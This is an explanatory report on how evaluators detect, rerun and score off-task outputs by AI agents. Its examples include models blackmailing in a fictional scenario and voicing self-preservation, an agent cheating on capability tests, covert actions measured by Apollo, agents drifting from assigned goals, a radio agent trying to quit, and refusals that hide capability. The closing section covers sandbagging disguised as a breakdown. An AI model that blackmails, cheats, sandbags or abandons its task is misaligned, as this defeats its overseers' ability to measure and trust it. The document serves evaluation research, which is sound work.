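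Suppose an evaluator resamples message 242 of the payroll session, in which the agent thanked the whole team, and 18 of 20 new replies also leave the task. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 of 20 replies, the interval is about 70% to 97%, so the farewell was not due to chance in sampling. The most likely cause is something in the context, although a tendency of the model or a persistent fault could produce the same result.

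If only 1 of the 20 replies leaves the task, the plausible range for the true rate is about 1% to 24%. The goodbye in this run was then largely due to chance, though the context may still have contributed. If an ordinary message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading off task, there would be only a 0.2% chance of seeing any departures in 20 new replies, so a single farewell would suggest that this input was much riskier than usual. To check the ordinary rate, the evaluator could draw 20 replies at each of 20 ordinary points in the session. If none of those 400 replies left the task, the ordinary rate would probably be below 1%.

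Restarting the session from earlier snapshots can show where the problem began. If 17 of 20 restarts from message 230 lead to a farewell, but only 1 of 20 from message 200 does, the decisive step is probably between those messages. An evaluator could find one step among 240 messages in about eight rounds of 20 restarts, or 160 in total, by halving the remaining range each round. This assumes that the risk rises at one point and stays high afterwards.

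### Changing the history

Suppose the payroll agent had written a status report at message 236 that wrongly described the project as finished. The evaluator deletes the report and resamples message 242 another 20 times. If 3 of the 20 replies leave the task, the range is 5% to 36%, well below the original 70% to 97%. If 14 do, the range is 48% to 85%, which overlaps with the original, so the evaluator needs more samples.

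Deleting a long passage also shortens the input. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can replace the passage in a second copy with neutral text of the same length. If farewells become rare in both copies, the passage's content was responsible. If they become rare only in the shorter copy, length is the better explanation. The neutral text should vary, since long runs of repeated filler can also cause strange outputs.

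Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that the choice of replacement text matters a great deal. They gave four open reasoning models a fictional scenario in which blackmail was possible, and inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. A model seems more likely to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit what it was writing. An evaluator who wants to replace a farewell should therefore use one of the on-task replies from the resampling test.

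Deleted ideas can also reappear later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence and kept resampling until its content no longer appeared later in the text. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the model's decisions, so the stated motive apparently did not drive the blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

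An evaluator could use the same test on a farewell that comes with a reason. If an agent writes that it is exhausted and then quits, the evaluator can remove the remark about exhaustion from its reasoning and see whether it still quits. If it does, the remark probably didn't cause the farewell.

Some influences are too spread out for a deletion test to find. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved increasingly long parts of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A long history of failed repairs might push an agent towards giving up in the same way, and deleting any one failure would make little difference.

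### A control for second chances

An agent may recover after an edit only because it got another try. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures this in a benchmark for models that diagnose other agents' failures. The agents handle refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. For each proposed correction, the software restores the state before the chosen step and checks that every earlier observation comes back identical. It then carries out the new action and lets the agent finish the task five times. As a placebo, it also replays the agent's original action five times.

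effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the correction and in one of five after its original action, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points.

Even failures that look systematic can disappear on a rerun. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They excluded 16 of these runs because the agent succeeded in at least two of five replays without correction. For the remaining 62, the corrections proposed by the best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, had an average effect of 51 points.

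Five runs are too few to diagnose a single case, since a result of zero in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. The failures were also ordinary mistakes, not off-task outputs. Canale and Soulis point out that a successful correction does not necessarily identify the earliest cause. Convincing the vending agent that its business was still open might have saved its run, but the trouble had started with a misread delivery date.

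### Asking in a fresh context

An evaluator can test the effect of the whole history at once by starting a fresh context. For the payroll agent, the evaluator would open a new session with the original instruction, a short factual account of the repairs so far and the "permission denied" error. If the agent asks for access in all 20 tries, the error alone does not make it say goodbye.

Luthra used this kind of comparison to study why chatbots affirm users' delusions. In simulated conversations, models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them in isolation, so they were able to see what was wrong. Models disagreed openly when told to be honest or to assess their own part in the conversation, but they went back to affirming the claims within a few turns. Luthra's best explanation, still untested, is that a brief correction cannot outweigh the model's own earlier agreement.

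Other explanations remain possible because a fresh context removes the user's earlier messages as well as the model's and makes the input much shorter. Replacing only the model's agreeing replies with neutral ones would be a more direct test. Luthra ran most of the interventions on a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and describes some of the samples as small. Long conversations don't affect all models this way. 404 Media reports on another study in which the safer models became more cautious as conversations with seemingly delusional users went on.

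### Copying a real deployment

Reruns are harder when an agent works with real customers, because nobody can return the world to its earlier state. Andon Labs deals with this by copying the environment. The agent keeps its real history up to the copy, and everything after that is simulated. Petersson says agents are much less likely to recognise such a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

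The company used a copy to investigate an incident in which a Gemini agent running a radio station agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. It repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. A single rerun with Gemini 3.5 Flash would have had about an even chance of missing the behavior.

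Models given the same request behaved very differently, which suggests that training matters a lot here, but a result of zero in 25 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%. The other models also presumably continued from a history that Gemini had written, and Macar and colleagues' results suggest that models may treat another model's text differently from their own. Playing a requested song is not an off-task output, but an evaluator could use the same method to replay the moment before a farewell in a real business.

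Simulated people also add variation. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes a check in which researchers replayed requests to a simulated project owner five times at each of 30 points. They rejected six of the replies, including one in which the simulated owner gave details it had never seen. An evaluator who resamples a single message can avoid this problem by keeping the other party's words fixed, but the problem returns once the conversation continues.

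### When reruns can't settle the cause

Providers change hosted models, and an evaluator usually cannot restore an old version. If a farewell no longer appears in reruns, a server update since the original session may have fixed the fault that caused it. Testing soon after the session reduces this risk. Alternating between the original and edited inputs also helps, because any change in the service then affects both.

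Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, does not guarantee an identical run. Servers group requests in varying ways, which can slightly change the scores the model calculates and lead to a different token. Even an exact repeat would be of limited use, because it would show that the farewell can happen again but not how often.

Comparing whole runs is especially risky. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which describes a system for improving scaffolds automatically, warns that the same agent code can take different paths on different runs, so a success after a repair may be luck. It recommends finding the step where the new run departs from the old one. If the two runs already differ at message 50, correcting a tool that the agent first uses at message 200 can't explain that difference.

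One cause can also hide another. Suppose the payroll agent's history contains two status reports that describe the project as finished, and either is enough to prompt a farewell. Deleting either one alone leaves the farewell rate near 90%, so both look harmless until the evaluator deletes them together. In another session, two passages might cause a farewell only in combination. Deleting either one would then stop it, so each could look like the sole cause.

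## Do off-task outputs hide what a model can do?

Off-task outputs can hide a capability, because an agent that says goodbye halfway through a task usually gets the same score as one that couldn't do it. The size of this effect depends on how evaluators score those attempts and whether they require one success or consistent success. In a British review of 6,390 attempts, refusals probably hid more than farewells did, since farewells tended to come late in attempts that were already going badly.

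### A review of 71 security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied agents working on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, for instance by exploiting a weakness in a program. Nine models, released by two unnamed developers between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. The institute calls one developer's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, from oldest to newest.

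An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. A goodbye did not end the attempt, so an agent that gave up early could keep saying goodbye each time it was prompted to continue, until it ran out of tokens.

The institute counted a task as solved if a model found the flag at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. The researchers then examined the transcripts to see whether software faults or poor prompting had lowered these figures.

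They first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright. A1, B2 and B3 started and then stopped engaging. B1 fell into repeated tool calls and comments, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent. A4 kept switching between approaches, which is poor work but still on-task.

Simple counts showed how common some of these problems were. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology with the submit tool, as if it were a flag. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A check for messages without tool calls would have missed these refusals.

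B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the review, reports that two agents did so in fewer than 50%. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 had nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, these long messages became more common as an attempt went on, and tool calls became rarer where the long messages appeared.

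Many of the long messages were resignations. In one that opened with "My dearest friend", A1 wrote that it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. The institute does not say whether the program was missing. If it was, the message was a useful report, though a florid one.

### What the scans found

For the scans, GPT-4.1 checked each message separately for a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The researchers first tried scanning whole transcripts, but single messages gave more reliable results. On ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 called the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. A1 used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages.

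The two newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever triggered a scan. A4 also called tools reliably, which fits this result. B5's result is less reassuring because more than 75% of its messages contained no commentary, and the scanner had instructions to mark empty messages as clean. Keyword searches found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage policy warning in 31%.

Continue prompts may have made B1, B2 and B3 less likely to return to work, because the prompts used up tokens and cluttered the context. The institute suggests that different wording in the system message and continue prompts might increase tool use, but it didn't test this.

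The researchers also acknowledge that they had no set procedure for the manual reading, scanned only some of the transcripts, and checked only a small sample of the scanner's answers. Scanning ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement, so scanning all 6,390 attempts could cost up to about £2,100 per statement. They could not say which problems better prompting would have fixed, or whether fixing them would have raised the pass rates, though they thought B4 might have done much better.

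B4's refusals affect the score in the same way as off-task outputs, though they are a different behaviour. Their effect depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused a random 30% of attempts, its score would barely have changed, because the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task is about six in a million. If it had refused every attempt at the same 30% of tasks, it would never have tried about 21 of the 71. The second pattern seems more likely, because B4 hardly used Python or the command line on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that the researchers plotted.

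The farewells probably prevented fewer successes. Most attempts with fewer than 100 messages succeeded, so an agent that could solve a task often finished before it had much chance to resign. Even the models that never resigned failed the ten plotted tasks. But the researchers chose those tasks because nobody had solved them, so the plots cannot show how often a farewell ended an attempt that would have succeeded.

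### Which failures are spurious?

A spurious failure is a failed attempt that would have succeeded with slightly better prompting, tools or settings. Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish spurious failures from real failures, which have no obvious fix, and from tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task might cause problems on another. Behaviours that resemble off-task outputs appear in all three groups.

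| Behaviour | METR's category |
|---|---|
| Giving up with plenty of token budget left | Spurious |
| Abandoning the task to pursue some particular goal | Spurious |
| Frequently choosing the same unhelpful action | Spurious |
| Failing because a bug cut off the instructions | Spurious |
| Getting distracted from the goal or forgetting it | Real |
| Struggling to use information from earlier in the context | Real |
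| Giving up too easily on a particular approach | Tradeoff |

A soup recipe in the middle of a programming task could be abandonment or distraction. Under the guidelines, a failure classed as a spurious habit should be one that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct, and that GPT-4 could learn to identify accurately. It should also appear several times, mostly in the same direction. A single recipe doesn't meet this repetition criterion, though a farewell that one model writes in 20 sessions easily does.

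METR reasons that a little training or a better scaffold can remove a consistent habit, while an isolated lapse might be a sign of general unreliability. This seems backwards to an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do, since a one-off accident is the easiest failure to fix by trying again. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not tested whether the categories behave as expected.

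When a spurious failure appears in the final test, the guidelines let evaluators fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. The last option is generous because the goal is to measure what a model could do with moderate extra effort. For the same reason, evaluators may not use exclusions or reruns to lower a score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR's guide to testing autonomous agents also warns that wrongly calling failures spurious makes a model look more capable than it is.

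### Three ways to score the same attempts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It succeeds in 40, fails in 45 while staying on task, and leaves the task in 15.

| Treatment of the 15 off-task attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Drop them | 40 / 85 | 47% |
| Count them as successes | 55 / 100 | 55% |

The first and last results are bounds on how well the agent would have done if it had always stayed on task. With n attempts, s successes and d off-task attempts that did not succeed,

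s / n ≤ success rate without off-task outputs ≤ (s + d) / n

The bounds are d/n apart, which is 15 percentage points here. They don't account for sampling error. With only 100 attempts, the 95% interval around the lower bound reaches down to about 31%, and the one around the upper bound reaches up to about 64%.

Dropping the 15 attempts gives a single figure between the bounds, but it assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other 85. That assumption fails if harder tasks cause more off-task outputs. The same 100 attempts might break down like this:

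| Tasks | Succeeded | Failed on task | Left the task | Success rate with off-task attempts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts at easy tasks | 34 | 14 | 2 | 71% |
| 50 attempts at hard tasks | 6 | 31 | 13 | 16% |
| All 100 | 40 | 45 | 15 | 47% |

Dropping the off-task attempts removes 13 hard ones but only 2 easy ones, so the remaining sample is easier than the original. If the agent had stayed on task and done as well as it did in other attempts of the same difficulty, it would have had between three and four more successes, for a rate of about 44%. An evaluator can correct for the easier sample by averaging the rates for easy and hard tasks. The correction doesn't work for a task on which every attempt went off-task, because no attempts remain to estimate a rate from. Rerunning the task can provide an estimate if some of the new attempts stay on task.

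An early version of Khanal and colleagues' study had a similar bias. Three models run on free accounts reached their daily request limits after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing attempts inflated the models' success rates by up to 15%. Chroma's exclusion of non-attempts from its accuracy scores could have the same effect if models more often skipped the texts they would have copied badly.

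Tests of people have this problem too. METR (2026) leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because people often fail for unrelated reasons. If it treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, its estimates would rise.

Partial credit keeps some information that a pass-or-fail score discards. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six weighted parts and sum the weights of those an agent completes. On tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.55 by this method but fully completed only 39% of them. An agent that says goodbye after finishing most of the parts would get credit for them, but its score wouldn't show whether it could have finished the rest.

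### One success in ten, or ten in ten

Off-task outputs affect some success measures far more than others. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. AISI's pass rates are pass@10. An agent with a 15% chance of leaving the task on each attempt stays on task in all ten attempts only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). The table shows the effect on tasks of different difficulty. In each cell, the first figure is for an agent that never leaves the task, and the second is for one that leaves it in 15% of attempts.

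| Chance of success while on task | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% → 85% | 100% → over 99.99% | 100% → 20% |
| 47% | 47% → 40% | 99.8% → 99.4% | 0.05% → 0.01% |
| 5% | 5% → 4.25% | 40% → 35% | Practically 0 in both cases |

When a model gets ten attempts at an easy or moderate task, off-task outputs have almost no effect on its chance of at least one success. On a very hard task, each lost attempt matters more, and that chance falls by about five percentage points. Evaluators looking for the first sign of a dangerous ability are often using tasks this hard.

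These figures assume that off-task outputs occur at random. If the agent instead always went off-task on the same 15% of tasks and always solved the rest, it would score 85% both for at least one success in ten attempts and for ten successes in ten. Extra attempts would not hide the problem, and the score for consistent success would be much higher than the 20% in the table.

In real evaluations, a model's successes and failures often cluster by task. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of tasks in all eight. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent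 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators should therefore report off-task outputs by task as well as overall.

### Is leaving the task a lack of capability?

Off-task outputs should count as failures when the question is what an agent delivers unaided. If a company leaves an agent to repair its payroll program overnight and the agent says goodbye instead of finishing, the company gets no benefit from the agent's ability to make the repair. Some work also needs more consistency than a best-of-ten score can demonstrate. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, either because reliability is critical or because the results are hard to check. An otherwise perfect agent with a 15% off-task rate would fall far short of that.

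The case for treating off-task outputs as a nuisance is strongest in tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could do for a skilled user. If the model says goodbye mid-task, an attacker can start again or change a line in the scaffold to prevent it. Counting the goodbye as inability would therefore understate the risk. If a model found the flag in four of ten attempts at a hacking challenge and wrote poetry in the other six, the six failures would be weak evidence that it lacked the skill.

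But restarting does not always undo the effects of a failed attempt. In a capture-the-flag task, the software confirms a correct answer and a wrong one has no consequences, but an agent that starts writing irrelevant messages inside a real company's network might alert the defenders and lose its access. One good report among ten is also much less useful than a pass@10 score suggests if nobody can tell which one is correct. Even an estimate of a model's maximum capability should therefore count some off-task outputs as failures when the task allows only one try.

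The scaffold complicates the case for counting off-task outputs as inability. If a better continue prompt prevents most farewells, a low score reflects the evaluator's choice of prompt as well as the model, and a company using the agent could make the same fix. A result for unaided work should therefore come from the scaffold that people will use. For an upper estimate, evaluators should make the easy fixes first and then give the range for the off-task outputs that remain.

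### What evaluators do in practice

METR currently uses a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then makes about 1,000 attempts at a larger test set, six per task, and restarts attempts when the infrastructure breaks. Software and people flag possible cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change any scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, but has no separate step for off-task outputs. It might therefore fix a habit of saying goodbye during development, but would probably count a rare farewell in the final test as a failure.

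METR (2026) scores each attempt as a pass or a fail and uses the results to estimate a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which an agent would succeed half the time. If h is the time horizon and β is a number that sets how steeply success declines, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed half the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which makes β about 0.82. If an agent with this curve also left the task in 15% of its attempts at every length, it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 1 hour 45 minutes, so its measured horizon would be about a third shorter. That change is small compared with METR's 95% interval, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

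METR also read many failed attempts by an earlier version of that model. Some failures came from faulty tasks, such as those with ambiguous instructions. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR calls this "a highly biased procedure" because it looked for faults only in failed attempts. It did not look for faults that let an agent pass when it should fail. The same exclusion raised GPT-5's horizon by about as much, so it hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

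Reminding a model to submit its work can recover some successes that an evaluation would otherwise miss. METR's scaffold reminds an agent to submit its solution when it is nearly out of tokens, and some models' scores rose near the end of their token budgets as a result. These agents apparently had a usable answer but hadn't submitted it.

Most published work on disputed attempts is about cheating. METR (2025) built a collection of reviewed transcripts, focused on cheating and deliberate underperformance, to test its automated monitors. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that the US government's testing centre uses to find cheating in its evaluations. Inspect Scout, which AISI developed with Meridian Labs, has broader uses, including finding bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

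Evaluators face the same choice about how to count cheating, though it differs from an off-task output because the agent is still trying to get a passing score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR published the result under each scoring rule.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
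|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Dropping the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust estimate. Instead, it judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

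## Do they distort tests of how a model is disposed to behave?

Off-task outputs can distort these tests in either direction, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a test gives an agent the chance to falsify a report, and the evaluator runs the test 100 times. In 20 runs, the agent goes off task before it reaches the decision. It falsifies the report in four of the other 80.

| Treatment of the 20 breakdowns | Calculation | Rate of falsification |
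|---|---|---|
| Count them as good behaviour | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Drop them | 4 / 80 | 5% |
| Count them as misbehaviour | 24 / 100 | 24% |

A test that checks only for a falsified report counts all 20 breakdowns as good behaviour, although those runs contain no evidence about honesty. Counting them as misbehaviour causes a much larger error, because real misbehaviour is often rare. The safety-testing company Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 took covert actions in 2.46% of runs, averaged over 24 environments, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so in 5.12%. If Apollo had mistaken breakdowns in another 3% of GPT-5's runs for covert actions, GPT-5 would have looked like the more deceptive model.

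### Motives and glitches

A message produced during a breakdown can easily be mistaken for evidence of a motive. The vending agent's report to the FBI could suggest a model that likes to inform on people, and a remark about needing a break could suggest one that resents its work. Running the same situation repeatedly can reveal the mistake. If one run produces a farewell, another a recipe and a third a row of hyphens, no single motive would explain all of them.

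The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real tendency as a glitch. Suppose an agent abandons 3 of 100 tasks with an odd message, and the evaluator attributes this to noise. If 20 reruns of those three tasks nearly always end the same way, while the other 97 tasks never do, the agent has a strong tendency to abandon those three, which is easy to miss in an overall rate of 3%. Features the three tasks share may then suggest a reason.

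Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistent a model's errors are by running each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

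Suppose a model does its task in 40% of runs and says goodbye in the other 60%. With squared errors, its incoherence is 40%. If it instead splits the failed runs equally between goodbyes, recipes and political speeches, it fails just as often but its incoherence rises to 60%.

In multiple-choice, coding and safety tests, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected, so any single answer would have been a poor guide to its disposition. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

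However, this measure can make a rare tendency look like noise. If a model's only failure is to say goodbye with probability p, its incoherence in the squared-error version is 1 − p. A model that says goodbye in 1 of 30 runs therefore scores about 97% incoherent, even if it does so for the same reason every time. To find such a reason, an evaluator has to change the situation and see whether the rate changes.

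### Four radio stations

Andon Labs' radio stations show how tempting it is to infer an AI's character from a single run. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 13 May 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents each received an internet station, $20 and the same instruction to develop a radio personality and make a profit. The agents chose and bought songs, planned programmes, spoke on air and answered listeners. They had been running for about half a year when the post was published.

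The table combines Andon's post with details from *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, The Decoder's news report based on that post.

| Station | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 from April | Took up political activism and tried to quit |
| Gemini | 3 Pro for the first week, 3 Flash until 28 April, then 3.1 Pro | Fell into corporate jargon and one catchphrase |
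| Grok | An earlier version, then Grok 4.3 in May | Broadcast stray code and repeated one weather message |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 by May | Stayed calm and mostly talked about music |

DJ Claude became preoccupied with a fatal shooting by US immigration officers in Minneapolis, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. It also talked about strikes and questioned its own working conditions. On 4 March, it complained on air that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigration justice organisations.

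Andon tried to keep the station going with automatic messages of encouragement. According to the company, DJ Claude treated them as coming from an authority and became more defiant. These messages worked much like continue prompts, so some of the defiance may have been a response to them. Andon could test this by restarting the station from early March with neutral messages or none.

DJ Gemini began well, but within 96 hours it was pairing accounts of mass deaths with ironic songs. It followed an account of a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people with the dance song "Timber". Its reasoning shows that the pairing was deliberate, not a glitch. The jargon came later, after Andon switched to Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. The phrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January, reached 229 uses a day by 14 January, and was in about 99% of the station's commentary for 84 days.

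Grok's output looks more like a breakdown. Typesetting code and private reasoning appeared in its broadcasts, and one segment consisted only of the word "post". It repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days. After the switch to Grok 4.3, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained speech, although that speech sounded more natural.

Much of this was not clearly off-task, because an instruction to develop a personality allows a political or morbid one. Most of it was not abrupt either. DJ Claude's attempt to quit was the closest thing to a farewell, but it followed weeks of related broadcasts.

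### What one station per model can show

One run shows that a model can behave in a certain way under those conditions, but it gives very little evidence of how often the model does so. By the Wilson interval, a station that quits in its only run is compatible with a true quitting rate of 21% to 100%, and one that doesn't quit is compatible with a rate of 0% to 79%. These ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't establish that Claude is more inclined to quit than GPT.

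Even those ranges are too generous, because Andon picked out the strangest behaviour after seeing it. Months of broadcasting do not solve the problem, since one day at a station influences the next, so Gemini's 84 days of the same catchphrase are closer to one observation than to 84.

Andon thinks DJ Claude's choice of cause was "probably arbitrary", and that different news would have led to similar activism about something else. Running twenty copies of the station, started in different weeks, could test this. If most became activists for different causes, that would be good evidence of a tendency towards activism. If only one did, the original station's activism was probably an accident.

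The format of the stations may also encourage political talk. DJ GPT mentioned real political figures and organisations only 1.3 times a day on average, but the other three stations each had several days with more than 100 mentions. An agent that must fill every hour and can search the news will probably talk about politics whether or not it is disposed to activism.

Each station's behaviour changed after its model was switched, even though its assignment stayed the same, which is some evidence that the model matters. DJ Claude has apparently been more stable since the switch to Opus 4.7. But other things changed at around the same time. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, reports that stations with almost no listeners gained thousands after the announcement in May. Andon also moved the stations to a different scaffold. Running the old and new models side by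 side from the same history would remove most of these differences.

### Gradual changes of goal

Goal drift can be measured more rigorously than a radio personality. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system message set a goal, such as low carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed towards a competing one, such as profit. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other, which allowed the researchers to score drift from the agent's trades:

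drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative scores count as 0. Each model had 20 runs per setting.

When the system message simply stated the goal, drift after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal significantly reduced drift in every case. Low drift may therefore reflect a clear prompt as much as a steady disposition.

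In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters of pursuing profit under the hardest conditions, it often failed to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. Clearing the history but keeping the portfolio removed the upward trend. The agents were apparently continuing the pattern of their own earlier trades, which is a form of context contamination.

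In another test, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense. Drift increased with the amount of nonsense, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test also shows a problem with the drift score. An agent that copies the nonsense can't call the trading tools, so it invests nothing and gets the maximum score. An agent that says goodbye and stops trading would score the same as one that has switched entirely to the competing goal. Their trades would tell them apart, since the first has bought nothing and the second has bought the wrong stocks.

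*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps. The other models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

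Results varied widely among the ten runs per model, and every takeover in this test began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might have changed the ranking. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room. The takeover results also help interpret the radio stations. If Opus 4.7 became calmer even after inheriting a history full of DJ Claude's activism, that would be stronger evidence of a difference between the models than if it had started fresh.

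Menon and colleagues left out the distracting requests from co-workers that the original study had used as a form of pressure. In early tests, these requests often caused long loops of responses without adding much to goal drift. An agent can therefore get stuck in a loop without changing its goal. Drift also moves towards a competing goal and tends to grow as examples of the competing behaviour accumulate, whereas a sudden soup recipe serves no such goal.

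### What short tests miss

Some tendencies appear only in long sessions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access with monitoring of whole sessions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training could improve this.

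The unwanted actions came from persistence in pursuing a task, so they were not breakdowns. But for either kind of behaviour, repeating a short test cannot always replace running a long one. Suppose each message has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting some behaviour. One session of 2,000 messages and 20 sessions of 100 messages both have a 63% chance of revealing it. If the behaviour can begin only after message 500, the long session has a 53% chance of revealing it, while the short ones have none.

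Longer tests also give a model more opportunities to break down. An evaluator who extends a test to find a real tendency should therefore expect more strange messages unrelated to that tendency.

### Deliberate underperformance

A sandbagging agent could make its deliberate failure look like a breakdown, for instance by saying goodbye halfway through a hacking challenge. Three changes to the test could help distinguish sandbagging from a real breakdown.

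| Change | If the farewells are breakdowns | If they are deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise high scores in one version and low scores in another | Similar rates in both | More farewells when high scores are penalised |
| Add or remove signs that this is a test | Little change | The rate changes |
| Swap a dangerous task for a harmless one of equal length and difficulty | Little change | Farewells cluster in the dangerous task |

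Both versions of the penalty need similar wording, because an alarming note could itself lead a model off task. The tasks also need to be equally difficult, because hard tasks may cause more breakdowns. A dangerous task may also trigger ordinary refusals, which the evaluator should count separately from breakdowns.

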